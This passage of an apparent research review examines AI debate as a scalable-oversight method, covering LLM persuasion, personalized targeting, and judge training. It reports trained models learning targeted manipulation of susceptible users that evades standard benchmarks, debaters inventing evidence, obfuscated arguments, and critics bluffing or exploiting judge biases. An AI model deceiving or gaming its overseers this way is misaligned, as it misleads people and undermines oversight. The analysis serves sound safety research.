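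The format may also have affected how much personal data helped. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so picking the right argument may have mattered more than in a long conversation with room for several. In the UK conversations, even a model without personal data could read the participant's replies and answer them. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of having personal information in advance, and are little evidence of how much it helps to answer people's reasons.

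That value could be larger. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word message it wrote, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. Some of this advantage may come from responding to what people said, but the conversations also gave the models more time and space to argue.

The charity study suggests one reason why demographic tailoring adds so little on average. Appeals written for a group other than the reader's consistently did worse than generic ones. A debater that guesses a judge's values from their age and party will sometimes guess wrong, and those losses could cancel much of the gain from correct guesses.

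*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found almost no overall difference, with a standardized effect of 0.02. Only one of the 12 comparisons used personal data, and it came from the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Because the meta-analysis compares AI with people, it does not estimate how much personal data helps an AI persuade.

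### Small averages and targeted tactics

Training can reward a debater for exploiting differences between judges even when the average gain is small. Suppose that a debater can use an ordinary argument, which moves every judge by 10 points, or invent an expert consensus, which moves 2% of judges by 50 points and the rest by only 5. Inventing a consensus for every judge would average 5.9 points, so training would discard the tactic. But if the debater could recognize the susceptible judges and use the tactic only on them, its average would rise from 10 to 10.8 points.

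In this example, personalization adds 0.8 points on average, less than the 1-point ceiling in the UK conversations. But a false claim moves each susceptible judge 40 points further.

The debater would not even need to recognize these judges reliably. If p is the probability that a judge is susceptible, the invention earns more than the ordinary argument when:

50p + 5(1 − p) > 10

This is true whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11%. Since 2% of all judges are susceptible, a remark slightly more than six times as common among them as among other judges would raise p to that level. When p is just above the threshold, about eight of every nine judges who heard the false claim would have been more persuaded by the ordinary argument.

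With reinforcement learning, a model can try many approaches on many judges and be rewarded for whatever works on each kind of judge. A model that only receives personal data in a prompt gets no such feedback on how to use them. Hackenburg and colleagues trained two of their versions with personal data, but without reinforcement learning.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) shows that training can produce a targeted policy. The researchers trained a small Llama model on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who felt tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. Some users, labeled "gameable", approved when the model encouraged the harmful act. The gameable users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the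 therapist, while other users' descriptions suggested independence.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give the others appropriate advice. The result did not depend on hints about gullibility, since the model could also learn to use other differences between the descriptions.

Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not reveal the problem. After training with 2% gameable users, the model scored about the same as the original. Debate developers could also miss a targeted tactic if they looked only at average behaviour. A better test would be to run the same debate twice, changing only the remarks that reveal the judge's character, and check whether the debater makes different factual claims.

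These experiments used simulated users and rewarded approval instead of belief shift. Williams and colleagues also built the weakness into the users, so the results don't show how many real judges would have such a weakness. But people seem to differ in how they respond to deception. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a study in which the effect of deceptive AI arguments varied with people's prior stance, their knowledge of the topic and how involved they felt in it.

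A debater may be able to adapt to a judge without being given a profile beforehand. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) describes a system trained to ask for charitable donations. After each exchange, the system estimates the listener's personality from the latest messages, as a list of 81 numbers, and uses the estimate to choose among 27 persuasion strategies. Versions with the estimate generally earned higher rewards than versions without it.

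This is weak evidence that the method would persuade people, because the listeners were simulated and other models predicted the rewards. The model that predicted agreement explained only about 1.5% of the variation in the data, so a higher score from it means very little. The study does show how easily developers can build this kind of personalization into training, using only what the listener writes.

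### The judge's prior

A debater rewarded for shifting a judge's beliefs would probably benefit most from knowing what the judge already believes. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders and tested whether 14 participant characteristics affected how much more persuasive the AI was. Only initial attitude and knowledge of the issue clearly did.

The AI led by 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among people at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who already agree have less room to move, which may explain part of the difference. The lead varied less with knowledge, from 7.0 points among less knowledgeable people to 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones.

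The total effect of AI persuasion follows the same pattern. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models moved people who initially disagreed by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points for all participants.

When developers assign the sides, a debater can't use the judge's prior to choose the easier one, but it can still use the prior to decide how to argue. If the judge starts at 95, the debater arguing for the proposition can gain at most 5 points and could lose 95, so its best approach may be to reassure the judge and avoid difficult questions. If the judge starts at 20, the same debater could gain 80 points and lose only 20, so it has more reason to risk a dramatic claim that might be false. Such a debater would teach little to judges who agree with it and make its least careful arguments to judges who disagree.

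A debater can also use the prior to choose arguments that flatter a judge's existing views. A debater arguing for the wealth tax could tell a judge who wants lower taxes that the revenue would pay for an income tax cut, and tell a judge who wants better public services that the same revenue would pay for hospitals. The government could not spend all the revenue on both, but neither judge would see the other's debate. Developers could look for this by comparing what a debater tells different judges about the same proposition.

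A debater can fairly argue from a judge's own principles, for example by asking a judge who believes that people should keep only what they have earned whether that belief supports a tax on inherited wealth. But the debater could earn the same reward by appealing to a prejudice. A judge who dislikes foreigners might become more favorable to the tax after hearing that foreign landowners would pay most of it.

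### Hiding the judge

The training system needs the judge's initial rating to calculate the reward, but the debaters don't need to see it. Developers could withhold it, along with everything else they know about the judge. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are usually harder to target than users because the model has no information about the individual rater. It can therefore only learn tactics that work on raters in general.

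In 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the models that switched sides to suit a described judge rarely did so when the researchers gave no description. This is some evidence that withholding information about the judge reduces personalization. However, the models had no debate training, and this part of the experiment tested only which side they chose, not how they argued for it.

In the example of the invented consensus, a debater that could not tell judges apart would do better with the ordinary argument. But if more than one judge in nine were susceptible, it would do better by citing the invented consensus to everyone. Hiding the judge therefore protects against tactics that exploit rare weaknesses, but not against those that exploit common ones, such as readily accepting arguments for what one already believes.

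Hiding the judge's opinions from debaters also works poorly if the same judge scores every debate, because a debater could learn those opinions from the rewards alone after thousands of debates. Carro and colleagues used one model as the judge throughout. When they repeated a scenario with different debaters or a different order of arguments, the judge chose the same side 78% to 86% of the time, depending on the format. The researchers think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role, though one side may have been easier to defend in some scenarios.

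Judges also reveal their views when they ask questions. A judge who asks "Wouldn't the rich just leave?" reveals both a doubt about the wealth tax and the reason for it. In another setting that Williams and colleagues tested, the model inferred users' political opinions from their questions and learned to agree with even the most extreme opinions. A judge's wording may also reveal personal attributes, which Salvi and colleagues note that AI systems can infer from what people write online.

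Developers could have another model rewrite each question in neutral language, which would remove spelling habits, tone and phrases such as "speaking as a farmer". It would not hide the judge's worry about emigration, because the debater has to know about the worry to answer it. Mixing the judge's question with several from other people would make it harder to tell which one the judge cared about, but it would also mean more reading.

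Another option is a panel of silent judges with different views who all read the same debate. The debater's reward would be their average belief shift, which would be less noisy than a single judge's. To earn a high reward, an argument that appealed to one judge's prejudice would also have to persuade the others. Silent judges couldn't ask about the point that matters most to them, so developers could collect common objections from people outside the panel and give them to both debaters in advance. The debaters could then answer real people's objections without knowing which of the judges, if any, shared them.

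## Whether an opposing debater corrects the reward

In most of the persuasion experiments described so far, nobody argued back, so a defender of debate can argue that the results show little about debate. A debater who invents a survey takes a risk, because the opponent can see the same evidence and gains every point the debater loses. If opponents reliably expose false claims, a belief-shift reward needs no separate penalty for making them.

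An opponent can also counter paltering. If the debater in the high-street example truthfully reports that 12 shops closed, the opponent can add that 20 opened.

### When lying stops paying

This defence assumes that the opponent can find the flaw and explain it in the space available, and that the judge will recognize that the explanation is right. It also assumes that the debaters are about equally capable, because otherwise the more capable one could win with the weaker case.

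Suppose that a false claim earns 6 points if the judge goes on believing it and costs 6 points if the opponent exposes it. The debater could instead make a true claim worth 2 points. If p is the probability of exposure, the false claim pays better when:

6(1 − p) − 6p > 2

This is true whenever p is below one in three. Suppose the opponent finds the flaw 70% of the time, explains it clearly in 70% of those cases, and convinces the judge in 70% of the cases it explains clearly. The probability of exposure is then 0.7³, about 34%, which is barely enough to remove the incentive to lie. If any one of the three rates drops to 60%, exposure falls to 29% and the incentive returns.

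The harsher the judge's reaction, the less often the opponent needs to expose a debater. If a debater loses 20 points when caught, because the judge also stops trusting its other claims, a 16% chance of exposure is enough to correct the reward.

Developers can keep the debaters equally skilled through self-play, in which one model learns to argue both sides. But self-play doesn't give both sides equally good evidence, and the debater with the weaker case still has more to gain from a false claim.

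### Competing persuaders in economics

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether competition between interested parties brings out the truth when the information they give a decision maker is verifiable, so they can withhold facts but cannot invent them. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize one of its results as saying that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

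Two debaters with a belief-shift reward meet this condition. Whether the proposition is true or false, the debater arguing the correct side gains most when the judge becomes certain of the right answer. But Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally sufficient when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. Cao and Sun's example, in which an audience averaged two advocates' selected figures and got the wrong answer, is such a case.

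The result is also about parties who already have the evidence. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) instead consider persuaders who each choose an investigation without knowing what it will find, and must let an ideal judge see the result. They show that on a yes-or-no question, the judge learns the truth in every equilibrium, except in what they call the "knife-edge case" where the persuaders are indifferent between all the investigations they could run.

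A belief-shift reward falls into this exception because every investigation has an average reward of zero with an ideal judge. Neither debater has a reason to look for evidence, and there is an equilibrium in which both find nothing. A verdict reward avoids the problem because it jumps when the judge's decision changes. The belief-shift reward is linear, which stops a debater from manipulating an ideal judge by designing a clever test but also removes the incentive to inform that judge.

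The problem is smaller for debaters who start out well informed, because a debater who already knows that the evidence favours its side expects to gain by showing it. Large language models contain a great deal of knowledge before a debate begins, so the missing incentive would matter mainly when debaters have to do new research, such as running a simulation whose result they cannot predict.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

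Even a debater who knows the other side is wrong may be unable to show why. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no solution to them.

For example, a debater might argue that a wealth tax would shrink the economy and support this with a 100-step model. The opponent is confident that the conclusion is wrong, but neither debater knows which step fails. If the debate has time to examine only one step, the opponent has to guess and will pick the faulty one 1% of the time. In the other 99% of debates, the judge sees a challenge fail and may trust the model more. The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because some true conclusions also need 100 steps.

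Obfuscation undermines the idea that a judge has to settle only the last point in dispute, because the debaters can narrow their disagreement to the crucial point only if one of them knows where it is. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a dishonest debater can produce an obfuscated argument with little computation, but an honest opponent may have to solve a much harder problem to refute it.

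One response is prover-estimator debate, in which one debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The estimator can therefore doubt all 100 steps a little without knowing which one is wrong. The prover then has to pick an estimate that it thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. However, the protocol's theoretical guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions do not depend on very small changes in these probabilities.

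Training can produce obfuscation even if the debater does not intend it. If opponents refute simple false arguments more often than complicated ones, more of the belief change caused by the complicated ones will remain at the end of the debate, and training will make them more common.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

The first clear successes for debate came from reading comprehension, where the debaters could read a story and quote from it, but the judge saw only what they wrote. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating several replies and keeping the most convincing one. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, and human judges reached 88% accuracy. Making consultants more persuasive did not help judges in the same way.

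Arnesen, Rein and Michael found the same pattern in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, where they trained the debaters instead of selecting their replies. The trained model won 82.5% of debates against the version it started from and learned to use more evidence from the story. But they doubted that refutation was the main reason debate worked better than consultancy, and credited a combination of other benefits of having two sides.

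An opponent seems to help partly by supplying missing evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues examined why human judges chose wrong answers in experiments with human debaters. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes involved evidence that the judge could not get from a dishonest consultant. An honest opponent can prevent this kind of mistake by quoting the missing passage.

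Judges still made other mistakes in debates. In 38% of their wrong decisions, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition. These errors contradict the premise that judges recognize a good rebuttal.

Model judges can fail in the same way. For *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. On logic puzzles, 11 of the 12 errors came from the judge's own faulty reasoning, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. On general-knowledge questions, 6 of the 12 errors involved an ambiguous question, which the dishonest debater interpreted in a way that suited its answer. Debaters have many chances to do this with contested propositions, because words such as "fair" and "harm" have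 several reasonable meanings.

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved debate instructions over 20 generations, keeping the ones that won most often and having a model write variations on them. In one run with a small model, instructions that won more also led the judge to more correct answers, with a correlation of 0.89. But in another run, instructions based on rational argument led for most of the generations before instructions based on deception overtook them in the last two. Rising accuracy early in training therefore does not guarantee that honest methods will keep winning.

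### When the judge can see everything

Debaters can easily help a judge when they have text that the judge can't see. On many contested propositions, though, the judge already knows the main facts and needs help weighing them. Those debates are closer to experiments in which the judge sees the whole problem.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic improved a combined score for recognizing right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points. In the other two, it made no clear difference.

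The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticism for itself. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic and the judge were about equally good at telling them apart, and the judges tended to summarize the criticism instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the two conditions are plausible.

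Both conditions are harder to meet on a contested moral question. It is unclear what would make a critic better than the judge at deciding whether eating meat is wrong, or how the judge would check. The critics in these experiments were also free to agree with the answer, so their disagreement was informative in itself, but a debater assigned to oppose a proposition will object to it whether or not it is true.

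### Training debaters on mathematics

Experiments without training cannot show whether an opponent restrains a debater that has learned what the judge rewards. The best test so far is the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, in which a Gemini model learned to solve mathematics problems in front of a weaker judge.

Without an opponent, the model learned to write text that appeared to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's own written analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

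With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept matching the correct answers for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines. The 2-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, while without a critic it fell. This stability matters for contested propositions because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

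The critic's opposition seems to have mattered more than giving the judge a second view. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two competing solutions without any criticism, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster than with one solution. In early tests, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver also did no better than no critic.

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by Gould, Martin and colleagues, reports a similar pattern, though on only ten programming questions. Choosing the answers that a lone judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing better criticism added no clear further benefit.

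However, the opponent can itself exploit the judge. In the early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers stopped this by limiting criticisms to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training will teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players in some way.

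Even with the limits, the critics did not become honest. They were instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training they often did, but by the end they rarely conceded. They pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but also complained about trivial ambiguities in the wording of the problem. With a 150-word limit, they began to use bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate. A tighter limit can also make it harder for a critic to explain a subtle error, which may take more than 150 words.

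The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Critics responded with what the researchers called "audacious bluffs", such as invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge's decisions more reliable, although the solver's replies became more aggressive, with capital letters and accusations against the critic.

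Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) obtained less encouraging results in a similar experiment. Their solver also became more accurate, but their critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. They used a smaller model that could already solve most of the problems, and restricted its reasoning to make the task harder. Kenton and colleagues regard their own setup as more realistic. Because the two experiments had different results, whether debate reduces or increases exploitation of the judge probably depends on details such as word limits and the strength of the judge.

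When the solver trained on only a fifth of the problems, its ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them, which suggests why exploitation is so hard to avoid. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. A debater trained on contested propositions would be in the same position, because it would need different facts for each topic but would meet the same general weaknesses in the judge.

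### The last word

An opponent affects what a debater learns mainly through its replies. Training compares several versions of the same turn, and the opponent's earlier turns are the same for all of them. The opponent therefore reduces the reward for a false claim only if it can answer the claim afterwards.

Nobody can answer the final turn, so it resembles consultancy, except that the judge has already heard the other side. This may partly explain why the critics in the mathematics experiments bluffed when they spoke last, and why the solvers became more aggressive when the researchers gave them the final reply.

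The last speaker can also have an advantage, whether or not they are honest. In 2025 experiments on moral and other subjective questions, Carro and colleagues found that the judge usually favoured the second debater when the two took turns. Developers can remove this advantage by having both debaters write at the same time, but then neither can answer the other's final turn. They could forbid new evidence in the last round, or end debates at an unpredictable point so that debaters never know whether a false claim will go unanswered.

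### Human judges

Two recent studies tested whether AI debate helps people judge factual claims on which they already have opinions. Neither trained the debaters.

Carro and colleagues (2026) used claims about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, and chose participants so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 Americans with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with GPT-4o arguing from scientific sources. In both studies, the lone consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

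| Study | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Almost 9 points of the 16-point gain in the first row could have come from the debate confusing judges into guessing. Judges had two options, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and these judges started below that. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, which is too small to show that the final 57.6% is better than chance.

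The COVID-19 study is stronger evidence because its judges started above chance and still improved. About half of the judges who started with the right answer abandoned it when a lone consultant argued for a false one. In debates, only 12% to 20% did, depending on their initial confidence.

But an opponent also makes it harder to correct judges' mistakes. A lone consultant who argued for the truth persuaded 75% of the judges who started out wrong. In debates, 33% to 62% of mistaken judges changed to the right answer, and the most confident were the least likely to change. The opponent reduced persuasion towards the truth, but it reduced persuasion towards falsehood more.

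Rahman and colleagues also measured how far judges' confidence moved towards the truth, which is close to a belief shift. After a debate, both mainstream and sceptical judges moved about 15 points towards the truth on average. After consultancy, sceptical judges moved 7 points towards the truth and mainstream judges moved 13 points away from it. If the researchers had rewarded debaters by belief shift, the debater defending the truth would have received a higher reward on average. This is the most direct evidence that the reward could favour the truth in two-sided debate with human judges, although training might teach debaters defending falsehoods to close the gap.

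The benefit may not extend to the model judges that developers would use for most of the training. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Rahman and colleagues had better results with model judges, which were 70% to 79% accurate on the COVID-19 claims after debates and less accurate after consultancy. They also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges.

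### Tricks available to both sides

An opponent can answer a false claim, but it's less clear how it should answer a manipulative style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or anchoring (relying on the influence of information the judge saw first). This raised the share of judges who chose that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The tactics worked in general, not only for the truth, since the researchers applied them equally to the side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect.

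The estimate may be too high for ordinary debates. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one model judge's decision, and they left the other side's text unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy. The four tricks also had effects too similar, and the groups were too small, to tell which ones worked.

A defender of the belief-shift reward might reply that tricks cancel out if both debaters use them. Let E be the effect of a debater's evidence on the judge and T the effect of its tricks. If these effects simply add up, then:

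reward for pro = (E_pro + T_pro) − (E_con + T_con)

If both debaters use a trick that moves the judge by 8.6 points, the effects cancel, as they would if both gave equally long lists of claims. But a debater that gives up the trick loses 8.6 points, and one that finds a trick twice as effective gains 8.6. Whatever the opponent does, an additional point of T adds as much reward as an additional point of E, so the zero-sum reward still selects for better manipulation.

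The cancellation also becomes less reliable as the tricks become stronger. Suppose the side with better evidence has a 5-point advantage, and the effect of each side's tricks varies randomly between debates. If this effect has a standard deviation of 2 points for each side, the side with better evidence moves the judge in its direction in 96% of debates. If the standard deviation is 10 points, this falls to 64%. The average advantage is still 5 points, but both the developer and the training algorithm would need many more debates to detect it.

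The belief-shift reward has one advantage over a verdict reward. Kovařík and Carey warn that a losing debater may complicate the debate on purpose, as losing players sometimes do in the board game Go, because a more random outcome gives it a better chance of winning. A belief-shift reward is linear, so randomness alone doesn't raise the debater's expected reward. Confusing the judge can still raise it if the judge goes back to their initial opinion after the opponent has made a strong argument.

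### Arguing for one's own view

Debate might also favour honesty on questions without an answer key, including moral ones, if models argue more persuasively for what they believe. Carro and colleagues (2025) measured four models' views on 145 subjective questions by asking each question several times and in different words. The models then debated both sides in front of another model. All four won more often when defending their own view.

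The judge may instead have agreed with the debaters' views before the debate, because language models learn from similar data and often share opinions. The researchers did not measure the judge's initial opinion on each question. A belief-shift measure, which subtracts the judge's starting view, would help separate this explanation from the first.

When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which view the model held, it usually rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. It also found that models cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more when arguing against their own view. Training could turn these qualities into larger belief shifts. The models had no debate training, so their advantage when sincere might disappear after they practised defending assigned positions thousands of times.

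### Transfer to contested propositions

Every improvement in accuracy described here requires an answer key, at least to measure it. Kenton and colleagues caution that a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one on subjective questions than in mathematics.

The difference in rewards may matter less than the difference in subject. The average vote that debaters earned in the mathematics experiments is much like a final credence, and subtracting a fixed starting credence would not change which attempts score best. The results might therefore also hold for a belief-shift reward on mathematics problems, though no one appears to have tried it.

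On a contested proposition, an opponent should help most with the factual parts. If one debater claims that France's wealth tax drove out half of its millionaires, the other can give the real figure, and the judge can understand why it matters. The opponent can help less when the first debater claims that people are entitled to whatever they earn. It can offer a counterexample, such as money earned from a monopoly, but it cannot show that the claim is false as it can with a wrong figure. A judge who finds the principle attractive may keep believing it, and the debater then keeps the reward for persuading them.

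Researchers could measure some of this without agreeing on the moral question. They could train debaters with belief shift as the reward, using propositions that combine disputed values and checkable facts. They could then count how many false or misleading factual claims remain uncorrected at the end of the debate, and how many of those the judge still accepts. To find out how much of the correction comes from refutation, they could compare debates where the opponent must write its turns in advance with debates where it can reply.

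## Training and choosing judges

An opposing debater can point out an invented survey or a missing fact, but the reward changes only if the judge sees that the objection is right. Developers could therefore try to improve the judging by training people to evaluate arguments, selecting those who already do it well, or combining ratings from several judges.

### Discerning and stubborn judges

Under a belief-shift reward, a good judge is discerning. They change their mind when a debater offers relevant support for a claim, not because the debater made more claims, flattered them or sounded confident. A stubborn judge barely changes their beliefs whatever the debater does, so it is hard to mislead them or to teach them anything.

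The difference matters because training compares a debater's options with each other. Suppose that a debater can either make a sound argument or invent some evidence, and that three judges would respond as follows:

| Judge | Shift after sound argument | Shift after invented evidence | Better option for the debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 12 | Invent evidence |
| Stubborn | 5 | 6 | Invent evidence |
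| Discerning | 10 | 3 | Argue soundly |

If a stubborn judge shifts half as far in response to every argument, invented evidence misleads them half as much, but the debater still learns to invent it. Some training algorithms rescale the rewards for each group of attempts to have the same spread, so halving every shift would make no difference to training. With human judges, smaller shifts could make training worse, because their ratings vary for reasons unrelated to the arguments. If that variation stayed the same while the true difference between two replies halved, developers would need four times as many judges to detect the difference.

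A judge who resists persuasion can also push a debater towards any tactic that still works. In the simulated Old Bailey trials, debaters trained against the stubborn juror fabricated more than those trained against a neutral one.

Researchers could measure a judge's discernment without knowing whether a contested proposition is true. They could write two altered copies of an argument, one that replaces its main evidence with an irrelevant fact and another that adds compliments and padding. The first copy would change a discerning judge's attitude much less than the original would, and the second would change it no more than the original.

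### Common weaknesses

People who check an AI's answers can become more confident in them even when the answers are wrong. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general problem for human oversight of AI. In the first experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Participants knew that it was mostly but not always right. Half of them first read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

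Debate removes part of this problem when developers assign the sides, because the judge doesn't know which answer the model would have given and so has no AI verdict to defer to. The judge's own opinion can still influence the verdict, so developers might do better to choose people who don't hold one firmly. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges who were less confident before the debate gained about 4 percentage points more accuracy from it than confident judges, although the difference was not statistically significant.

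People also seem to argue less with an AI than with a person. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies and always took the opposite view, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

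A debate judge doesn't have to argue back because the opposing debater does, but that debater will not raise every objection. Judges may also think of fewer objections themselves if they read passively. Developers could ask judges to write down their best objection to each side before giving a rating. This seems worth testing, since it takes only a few minutes per debate.

A little preparation does not remove such weaknesses. Liu and colleagues gave participants in their detective-story debates a practice round with immediate feedback, required them to read every turn in order, and offered a bonus for identifying the culprit, but rhetorical tricks still swayed verdicts.

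Some of judges' mistakes are lapses of attention. Human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* sometimes misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. Model judges have such lapses too. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* describes two debates in which the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question.

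### Training people to resist AI persuasion

Several randomized experiments published in 2026 tested whether preparation makes people harder for an AI to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave participants a short warning that people can instruct AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively.

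In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), participants played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and chose between responses to earn a reward. Along the way they learned how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that helps people during a conversation by labeling manipulative tactics in each message, highlighting the wording and explaining what the AI may be trying to achieve.

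| Study | Preparation | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Short warning | 3,208 | 48% less attitude change (95% interval 37% to 60%) |
| Fan and colleagues | Playing a model in training | 274 | 42% lower odds of doing what the AI wanted (4% to 65%) |
| Smith and colleagues | Labels during the conversation | 488 | 78% less belief shift |

These are large effects for such brief interventions, but they don't show that people became more discerning. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, every participant talked to an AI with a harmful hidden objective, so rejecting everything it said would have looked like success. Orchinik and Rand used political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides and did not compare good arguments with bad ones. The warning's effect did not vary significantly across topics or between factual and emotional appeals, as one would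 expect if it made people resist everything about equally. Including the AI's side in the warning also made no clear difference.

Fan and colleagues tested three versions of the AI. One made a legitimate request for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no stated reason, and one steered people towards a featured hotel. Training lowered the AI's success rate in all three, including the charity appeal. Among those who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity than untrained ones ($72 against $63) and less to the AI with no cause ($43 against $61). This could be a sign of discernment, but these figures exclude everyone who paid nothing, and training may have changed who paid.

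Another result hints that warnings affect weak arguments more than strong ones. In the conspiracy dialogues where the AI usually had the facts on its side, telling people beforehand that it would try to change their minds made no clear difference. But that notice was also milder than Orchinik and Rand's warning, because it did not mention selective or biased information, and the milder wording could explain the result just as well.

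All these experiments measured the effect in the same session, so they don't show whether a judge would still benefit a month later or after reading a hundred debates.

Inoculation has a longer record. It exposes people to a weakened form of persuasion so that they learn to resist stronger forms. The psychologist William McGuire developed it in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues for using it to teach people about AI, and cites a meta-analysis in which the protection extended to arguments that the training had not covered. Such protection would be useful in debate training, since debaters will keep finding new tactics.

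McGuire's method shows people weak arguments against something they already believe, which helps them go on believing it. Applied to judges, it could make them stubborn, which developers should avoid. A later version teaches people to recognize techniques such as false dichotomies and scapegoating. One field experiment taught these techniques with 90-second advertisements that reached about 5.4 million YouTube users. This version suits judges better because it doesn't favour either side of a proposition, although a judge who has just learned about false dichotomies may start to see them in sound arguments.

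None of these experiments taught people to analyse an argument, for example by working out which premises its conclusion depends on and what would follow if one were false. Such analysis is closer to the skill a judge needs. A useful trial would give trained and untrained judges the original and altered arguments described above. The training would have worked if trained judges changed their views less than untrained judges in response to the arguments with irrelevant evidence, but just as much in response to the originals.

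### Panels and shared errors

A panel of judges might cancel out some of its members' individual mistakes. In the human experiments by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting, which gives more confident judges more weight, produced the best results. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. The researchers formed these groups afterwards by combining judgments that people had made individually.

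Most of that gain came from the debate, not the voting. In the same data, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. Weighted voting added about 4 points to that, and ordinary majority voting added about 1. A small panel can offer roughly this much, since the majority of three judges who are each right 61.3% of the time, with independent errors, would be right 66.7% of the time. Letting people discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

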